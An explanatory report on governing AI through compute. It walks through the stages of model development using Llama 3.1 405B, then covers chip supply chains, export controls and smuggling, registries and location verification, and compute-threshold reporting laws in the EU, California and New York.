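# Overseeing AI from chips to release: which stage is the best point for control

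## What are the stages of making an AI system, and what can be seen at each?

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants are made in stages. A developer gathers chips and data, trains a model, adjusts and tests it, uses it inside the company, and then offers it to other people. Governments that want to oversee advanced AI have to decide at which stage to intervene. Some proposals would control who can buy the chips. Others would set duties for training and testing, or would leave development alone and regulate the released model or what people do with it. To compare these proposals, readers need to know who holds what at each stage and what an outsider could notice.

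*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names data, algorithms and computing power (usually shortened to "compute") as the three technical inputs to AI. Data is the text, code and images a model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures, written as software, that determine a model's structure and how it learns. Compute covers both the calculations and the hardware that performs them. For advanced models, that hardware is AI chips, which are high-end data-centre processors built for this work. All three inputs depend on a fourth, skilled people.

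Some of these inputs are easier to control than others. Once a dataset or an algorithm is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may track or direct researchers. A chip, by contrast, can perform only so many calculations a second, and while one company is using it another cannot. Chips also come from a small number of suppliers, so the debate about acting early is mostly about them.

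### From chips to a trained model

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a useful example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how it was made in unusual detail, though newer models have long since overtaken it. Meta had a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a single data-centre building and used up to 16,000 of them for this model. Each chip is rated at 700 watts, so 16,000 of them need about 11 megawatts before cooling and networking. A purchase on that scale leaves records with the chip supplier, the builders and the electricity company. Most developers rent their chips from a cloud company, which knows who they are, how many chips they rent and for how long. Meta owned its hardware, so no cloud company had this information about Llama 3.1 405B.

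The data left much less evidence. Meta took much of its text from the web, removed duplicates, adult sites and pages with a lot of personal information, and settled on a mix of roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text. An outsider would have had little chance of learning those proportions if Meta had not published them.

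The next stage was pre-training, the longest and most expensive computation. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Llama has 405 billion weights, and Meta adjusted them over 15.6 trillion tokens. The whole computation that produces a model's weights is called a training run, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

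A simple rule gives that total to a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a plain origin. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, which adds four. For Llama:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

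This agrees with the figure Meta reports. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual training data, uses the same rule to estimate that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fiftieth of Meta's figure.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so *UberWeb* counts only these active parameters in the formula. The Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, so using the total in the formula would overstate the training compute by a factor of about 21.

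Developers can also estimate the figure from their hardware use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act, let them multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With 16,384 chips running, Meta achieved about 400 trillion operations a second per chip, around 41 per cent of the theoretical peak. At that rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 67 days of uninterrupted work. An overseer who knew only how many chips were busy, and for how long, could therefore estimate the size of the run reasonably well without seeing any data or code.

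Before the main training run starts, a developer has a good estimate of its scale and at least a rough idea of some of the abilities the model will have. The Korean team began with about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, worked out how many FLOP that would provide, and designed the model to fit. Meta first trained a series of small models, each using at most 10²² FLOP, and extrapolated from them to choose the size of the large one. It also used them to forecast the large model's score on a test of reasoning, and the forecast was only slightly too low. The European Commission relies on such estimates. It expects developers to estimate their compute before the large run begins, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate passes 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure is a training-compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which legal duties apply.

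During a training run, the developer collects a detailed record. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions over 54 days, 419 of them unplanned and most of those due to faulty hardware. Outsiders see almost none of this. One exception is electricity use. When thousands of chips pause or restart together, the data centre's demand can swing by tens of megawatts, which Meta describes as stretching the limits of the grid. A grid operator might well notice the swing, but could not tell from the meter whether the data centre was training a language model, or which one.

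### A file that can be copied

The finished model is a file. At two bytes each, Llama's 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Meta trained the model on 16,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Eleven of those chips can hold the weights, though in practice one would use sixteen, since the servers come with eight each. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Theft may go unnoticed because the owner still has the original file.

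Once a training run ends, an overseer has to watch the trained model, a file that can be in many places, as well as a building full of machinery. Sastry and colleagues rate the detectability of compute as high and that of a trained model as low.

### Post-training, testing and internal use

A freshly pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training fixes that, and Meta put Llama through six rounds of it. In each round, human annotators compared answers from different models, and Meta used their preferences to train a second model to score answers. Llama then produced a batch of answers to each prompt, typically 10 to 30, and the scoring model picked the best one for use as a training example. Each round ended with a step that trained Llama further towards the kind of answer people had preferred.

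Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, and it is usually much cheaper than the original training. Meta's largest models went through 8,500 to 9,000 steps in the main fine-tuning stage, compared with 1.2 million scheduled for pre-training. Such a small amount of training barely affects chip counts or power bills. Yet it taught the models to use tools and markedly improved their coding and reasoning. Meta also used fine-tuning to build in safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Safeguards in general include trained refusals, filters and account checks.

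Testing happens on the same premises. Meta evaluated its models on standard benchmarks, had people compare them with competitors' models, and ran safety tests. The developer owns the results, and outsiders see only what it publishes or is legally required to disclose.

Internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model before or without offering it to outsiders, is even harder to see. It can begin as early as the preparation of training data for the next model. Meta had Llama 2 judge which web pages were good enough to train Llama 3, and it had successive versions of Llama 3 write and grade examples for the next round. (Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.) RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to protecting AI systems, also lists research support, automated decisions and threat monitoring as internal uses. A developer can do all of this without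 a customer or a public announcement. Meta was also testing unreleased versions of Llama that handled images, video and speech. The public knew about them in July 2024 because Meta chose to write about them.

### Release and everyday use

Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on the servers of the developer or a partner, and users reach it over the internet through a website, an app or a programming interface. Chips in those servers run the model to answer each request. Running a trained model is called inference. The weights stay private, and the operator has customers' account details and can record their requests.

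Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the training data and code are not public. Meta released its 405-billion-parameter Llama model this way, publishing versions from before and after post-training, along with a separate model for filtering inputs and outputs. The release is public, but Meta may have no record of what users then do with the model on their own machines, including any fine-tuning.

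Some arrangements fall in between. A developer can install a model on a customer's premises, and a cloud company can download open weights and sell access to them as a hosted service.

Across all users, inference takes more computing than training. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload. A popular service therefore needs large data centres, which are easy to find. But a single dangerous request needs very little computing. A company hosting the model may be able to pick that request out from millions of others, but probably nobody can detect it if the model runs on a private computer.

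### Three kinds of control

Proposals for overseeing AI fall into three groups according to what they act on. Each group includes some measures for observing AI development and others for stopping it, and the two kinds are easy to confuse.

| Kind of control | What it acts on | An example of seeing | An example of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What AI is made from, chiefly chips | A register of who owns large numbers of AI chips | Refusing an export licence for chips |
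| Process | Training, testing and internal use | A duty to report a training run or share test results | Forbidding a run until the developer meets safety conditions |
| Output | The released model and its uses | Incident reports, or a host's records of requests | Blocking a release, or closing a user's account |

The boundaries between stages are not always clear. A training-compute threshold measures an input, but the duties it triggers mostly concern testing and security, so it works as a process control. Laws and guides also differ on when the process begins. RAND starts with the gathering of data, people and chips, while the European Commission dates a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run, which leaves out the purchase of the chips and the small experiments beforehand. The starting point matters because a duty that applies only on release, for instance, doesn't cover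 a model that the developer keeps for itself.

A government can be free to inspect an AI model and still have no way to stop its spread. Once Meta had published Llama's weights, any government could download the model and examine it as closely as it liked, but none could recall the copies. Governments can also restrict training without being able to observe it. An export ban, for example, can keep chips from a buyer even if the authorities never find out what the buyer would have trained.

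### Why visibility is supposed to come first

Visibility is an overseer's ability to know who is building or using advanced AI, and with what capabilities. According to Sastry and colleagues, control over compute can give a government visibility, influence over who gets computing power, and the means to enforce rules. They argue that if a company ignores a law requiring certain safety measures during the training of advanced models, the courts can penalize it only if someone finds out, so without visibility the law binds only companies that would have complied anyway.

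Another reason they give is that governments need some view of where capabilities are heading so they can prepare, much as climate policy depends on forecasts. A further reason is that states will hesitate to sign an agreement limiting AI if they cannot check that the others are complying. They also report that until late 2023, the US government typically learned of a new advanced model when the company announced it to the public.

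The argument is strongest for rules about conduct inside a company, such as how it trains, tests or guards a model. It is weaker for controls that physically block access or apply to everyone alike. A filter on a hosted model can refuse a dangerous request without anyone knowing who sent it. An export ban can stop some shipments at the border, though catching smugglers also requires information. Harm can also reveal a breach after the fact, which may be enough for small harms but helps little with very large ones.

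Visibility also creates risks. Reports about training runs contain commercial secrets that rivals and foreign intelligence services would want, and close monitoring of what people compute can intrude on their privacy. Sastry and colleagues raise both risks and would exclude small-scale computing from such schemes.

In the Llama case, an outsider could most easily have measured the chips, the electricity and, by calculation, the FLOP. These all describe the size of the training run. But only Meta had the test results showing what the model could do and how well its safeguards held, until it published them.

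## Why are chips the easiest stage to watch?

An overseer trying to find out who is building an advanced model could look for the data, software, people or chips. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and elsewhere argued that chips are the best of these to watch. They reasoned that compute is detectable, excludable (people can be denied access to it) and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is highly concentrated. Governments already control some other dangerous technologies through their ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, covers chemicals used to make the weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

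Large clusters of AI chips are detectable, meaning that outsiders can find them, because they use a lot of power and give off heat. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, whose servers alone would draw more than 25 megawatts. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), infrared imaging could pick up the heat from an undeclared data centre. A determined owner might hide one by building it underground or inside another industrial plant, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way.

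Chips are excludable, meaning that their holder can keep others from using them. The holder can cut a chip's network connection or its power, and even a hacker who breaks in loses access once the holder notices. Algorithms are much harder to keep from others. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute can be measured because anyone with access to a data centre can count the chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. Few companies make the hardware, so there are few places to watch.

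Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on all four:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

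These ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. The "medium" for excluding people from a trained model averages two very different cases, a well-guarded file and a published one. The "high" for concentration reflects how few organisations work at the frontier, which helps little once a copy of a model is outside their control. The ratings for compute also depend on scale, because a cluster of 20,000 chips is hard to hide but a single chip is not.

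### From lithography machine to data centre

Chip production begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and developing them took decades and cost billions of dollars. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for making the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest.

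An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which keeps it supplied with data. Packaging companies combine the processor and memory in one unit. Usually one company designs the processor and another manufactures it. Among designers, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

Those market shares are out of date, but the supply chain is still narrow. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes it as extremely concentrated, with a small number of factories producing virtually all high-end AI chips and a handful of suppliers providing the memory and the lithography machines. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, so he has strong reason to look for ways the chain could become less concentrated. He finds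 none that seem likely soon, because new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

Chip design is now less dominated by one company than the old Nvidia figure suggests. Google, Amazon and Huawei also have their own chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Google's processors, called TPUs, alone match the computing power of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s. By Epoch's figures, that is about a fifth of the world's AI compute. Still, an overseer may not need to watch each designer separately, as long as most of them depend on the same few factories.

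The supply chain is much less useful for finding chips that companies have already sold. Barnett judges that tracking new production is considerably easier.

### Who owns the chips?

Ownership is also concentrated among the buyers at the other end of the chain. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owns the most, roughly a quarter. Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest American owners, and their share has been falling.

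Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the database behind these numbers, measures each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100. It starts from the revenue that chip companies report and divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The results are rough. The 90 per cent range for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the database lists the owners of a significant minority of the world's chips only as "Other". Even so, a research group with no legal powers could work out, mostly from sales, who owns most of the world's AI compute, and nobody could do the same for training data or algorithms.

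Accurate reports from these five companies would cover more than two thirds of the total. All five are American, so the United States government is best placed to ask for them, which gives it a good deal of power over everyone else.

### Export licences

The best-established tool is the export licence, which a seller needs before shipping a controlled product. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The rules identify controlled chips by their performance and exclude consumer products such as gaming chips.

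The policy has since loosened in one respect. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Its conditions, published in the Federal Register, cap a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers, and require the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users.

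The US tightened its chip export controls again in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Before the rule, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The rule now also covers chips for any overseas data centre that will rent large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

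Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the cutoff for "large" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the cutoff is about 760 H100s. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, that many chips would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the cutoff by spreading chips across them. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

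The same rule requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and designers from restricted countries now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This is meant to stop Chinese companies from using front companies to have AI chips made abroad. The narrow supply chain is most useful here, because checks at a few factories cover nearly every advanced chip in the world.

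### Registers, reports and customer checks

A licence application covers a planned sale, so the government can't use it to find the chip two years later. A proposed international registry would track chips after they are sold. Under Sastry and colleagues' version, manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip to a common ledger. Auditors could then visit the registered owner, who would be liable for any missing chips. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to fake, perhaps a physical fingerprint of the chip. How to add one cheaply was still an open question in 2024. Sastry and colleagues are less worried about unregistered production, because a secret factory for advanced chips would be extremely difficult to build.

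Governments can also ask the owners directly. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, if it had fast internal connections and sat in a single data centre. Reaching that threshold takes around 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as proof that such reporting is administratively workable, but points out that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to hide something.

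Chip owners are often not the users, so many proposals would have cloud firms check their customers, as banks do. The firm would establish who the customer is, who ultimately owns it and what it wants the chips for. Ansari describes a scheme by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which the firm adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At Meta's speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so the first warning might come at one or two million. A customer can avoid the warning by splitting the work among several cloud firms, unless the firms or a regulator compare records.

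Biden's order also required American cloud firms to identify their foreign customers. The two 2026 rules now require some customer checks. H200 buyers in China must screen remote users, and the November rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate whether a customer has owners in China or another restricted country. These checks serve export control, and neither rule requires checks on everyone who rents a large cluster.

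### Finding a chip by the speed of light

Location verification would let a chip's maker or a regulator check where the chip is after the sale. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key held in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

distance to the chip ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometres, which is closer than the Chinese mainland. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. To fake a short delay, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and use it on a machine near the server. A long delay is harder to interpret, because it could mean a smuggled chip or a bad connection.

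*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, reports that the method has worked in demonstrations on H100s. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make companies verify that their advanced chips stay where they are supposed to be. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists timed signals as one acceptable method, alongside on-site audits and regular certification by American companies that control the chips.

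The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law opposes the bill, arguing that location checks would be unreliable at scale and would add security weaknesses to American chips. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s device with built-in government access to encrypted messages, in which an AT&T researcher found a major flaw. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. This addresses the fear of remote shutdown but doesn't show that the added software would be free of flaws; that would take testing. The bill's option of physical audits avoids the problem but would require more inspectors.

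*Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. In July, senators were planning to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Nvidia has meanwhile deployed its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling.

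### The test case: China

Four years of US chip controls on China are the best available test of how well governments can watch and withhold chips. The record on watching is poor. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Press reports from 2025 describe shipments worth several billion dollars. In March 2026, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

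Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). It was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

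Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Chris McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes the case, drawing on *New York Times* reporting. In October 2023 the US blocked chip sales to companies with Chinese headquarters anywhere in the world. Three weeks later, a newly created Singapore company became Megaspeed's owner, and four days after that Megaspeed was a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. With a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, it then raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. None of the chips needed a licence, because the buyer was officially Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers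 kept supplying it.

Investigators have yet to establish what Nvidia knew, and Huang denies that he believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and did not get a number. The chips were easy to count at the factory and at the first sale, but after a resale or two, apparently nobody had the total. Ansari calls this a general weakness of export controls, which depend on someone being able to verify who has a chip after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. A registry or a location check might have caught the diversion, and the new licence requirement for Singapore would at least have brought Megaspeed's purchases to an official's attention.

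The controls look better as a way of limiting totals. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with about 1 million in Chinese hands, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Another 100,000 chips would raise the Chinese total by up to a tenth and the world's by about half a per cent. Epoch AI concludes that smuggling is unlikely to come close to closing the gap with the American companies. But 100,000 chips is six times as many as Meta used to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama model. A leak of that size is tolerable if the aim is to keep China's total well below America's, but a serious failure if the aim is to know about every large training run. Barnett makes the same point about any future agreement to restrain AI, arguing that the absolute number of untracked chips is what matters, however small their share.

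Chinese chip production also threatens the argument, because it creates a second supply chain that the US and its allies don't control. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, which may overstate its chips' performance. This was partly because official Nvidia exports had paused after the US tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Critics have long argued that controls would push China towards independence, while others reply that China was already moving that way before October 2022, and both may be right. The MATCH Act, which the Council on Foreign Relations expects Congress to pass by the end of 2026, would target this second supply chain by banning exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, an older type than its extreme ultraviolet machines.

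Restricting chip sales can also make chips harder to track. A licensed H200 sale creates a record of the buyer and a duty to screen remote users. Smuggled chips come with neither, and a stricter ban gives buyers more reason to smuggle. An overseer who cared only about visibility would probably prefer the licensed sale, but the main purpose of the US controls so far has been to limit China's compute, which is a reason to oppose the sale.

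### What a chip count leaves out

Even a complete and accurate register of chips would show only who could build an advanced model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving its models. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest had many other uses, such as choosing advertisements, ranking posts and improving search results.

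Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show who uses it or for what. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so a register of owners would list most of it under Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and the cloud firm CoreWeave. Google's chips serve its own AI lab, its other products and its cloud customers, and Epoch AI could not determine which kind of use takes the largest share of computing power at the big American owners.

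The November 2026 export rule already runs into this difficulty. It exempts data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products and videos, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers such systems less of a security threat. But many recommender systems now use the same kind of large model as chatbots and run on the same chips. Whether a customer with 5,000 of these chips qualifies for the exemption depends on what the chips are computing, which can't be determined by counting them.

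## How can a government know about a large training run?

A very large training run is the computation governments most want to know about, because several laws attach duties to one. Whether outsiders can notice it depends on how much hardware and electricity it needs. American laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the speed Meta got from its H100s, then:

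10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 40 megawatts.

This assumes that the chips are all in one place and run without a break. The 1.4 kilowatts is twice the H100's own rating, to allow for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for researching data centres uses overhead factors that would put the figure at about 1.5. The assumed chip speed is less certain. Meta trained with 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit ones, which could halve the number of chips. A developer in a hurry might use 116,000 chips for 25 days and draw 160 megawatts. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only a tenth as much computing, or 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts for 100 days.

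Forty megawatts is not much by the standards of late 2026. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 has about 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the computing power of Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, so the 100-day run would occupy 2 per cent of the site, or the whole site could finish it in about two days. In September 2024 the largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the same run would have occupied nearly a third of it. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since then, so a run of fixed size is getting harder to distinguish from a large site's other work.

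### Satellites, permits and power bills

An overseer can learn a lot without entering a building or asking anyone. Epoch AI looks in satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. It then estimates the site's power from the number and size of the cooling fans. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Permits for diesel generators and gas turbines provide further evidence, sometimes before construction starts.

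The method has produced errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It now estimates that its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Its database covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Sites below 100 megawatts, such as one built for the 40-megawatt run, are harder to find.

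Satellite images also don't show who is using the chips. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection also use them.

Governments can get electricity records that a research group can't. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems that data centres cause, describes training as a steady load that keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months. Demand for inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines. Three months of flat consumption would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but not proof of a training run. Ansari rates power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection, but notes that climate simulations and financial modelling can have similar patterns of power use.

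### What developers must report

The developer knows the size of the run, usually before it starts, so the simplest approach is to require the developer to report it. Four measures have used a compute threshold, and their requirements differ considerably.

| Measure | Threshold | Who tells whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer tells the federal government about the run and its security | During planning or training, so notice could come before the run |
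| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer notifies the European Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the run will reach it, so often before the run |
| California's SB 53 (from 1 January 2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning | The developer publishes a report; large developers also send risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The report by the time of release; summaries normally every three months; no notice of the run |
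| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning | Large developers file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services; reports and risk summaries much as in California | The statement before developing, deploying or operating such a model in New York; no notice of the run |

With Biden's order gone, the EU's act is the only one of the four that requires notice of a particular training run, and it applies to developers who bring a model to the European market. Trump's order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, asks companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this review is voluntary and covers finished models.

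California's SB 53 comes close to requiring notice of a large training run. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, covers any company that has "initiated the training" of a model it intends to take past 10²⁶ FLOP. The law therefore applies from the first day of the run, but the company does not have to tell anyone that the run has begun. If the company keeps the finished model for its own staff, it must send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but only if it and its affiliates together have revenue above $500 million a year. Companies of either size must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, within 15 days.

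New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary. The act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and adds the disclosure statement. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026), the statement lists the company, its main owners and three contacts. It lasts two years unless the facts in it change, so a company could begin and finish several training runs in that time without filing anything new. The office may add reporting requirements by regulation, and these might one day include notice of a run.

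All of these duties depend on developers calculating and reporting their compute honestly. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the US had an independent technical way to check reported compute or confirm that a developer had reported every run. Fines give developers some incentive to comply. California can charge a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeated one, but failing to file New York's disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, a 40-megawatt site costs about $1.2 billion. A company with a strong reason to hide a run would therefore probably not be deterred by the fine alone, but damage to its reputation may matter more.

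### Cloud firms and employees

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud firm's billing records provide a second set of figures. The firm also knows how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. A customer that kept 29,000 chips busy for 100 days would be hard to overlook. Ansari rates such records as deployable now, though they don't cover developers who own their chips.

Executive Order 14110 would have used these records by directing the Commerce Department to make American cloud firms report foreign customers who trained large models. The order (Federal Register, 2023) also allowed the department to require foreign companies that resell American cloud services to carry out checks.

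An employee may know things that billing records don't show, such as the purpose of a run or that a reported figure is false. SB 53 bars developers from punishing covered employees for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates.

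California's AI-specific whistleblower protection is narrow as a means of finding training runs. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would exclude many of the engineers who run a cluster. And since California doesn't require notice of a run, an employee who reports an unannounced one isn't necessarily reporting a violation. California's general whistleblower law still applies. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own. Even with better laws, an overseer can't rely on whistleblowers, because nobody knows in advance whether one will come forward.

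### Telling training from inference

An overseer who has found a large cluster and knows who is using it still needs to know whether the cluster is training a new model or answering customers' questions, because reporting thresholds count only training. The distinction matters even more for the international agreement that Barnett describes, which would ban training above a threshold but let people keep using existing models. He would restrict training because it needs so many more chips than running the finished model. If monitors can't tell the two apart, they have to forbid both or allow both.

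In each step of training, the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power. In a large run, this cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no comparable cycle, because requests arrive at different times and the mix of requests changes at every step. Training also takes extra energy because it works backwards through the model to adjust the weights.

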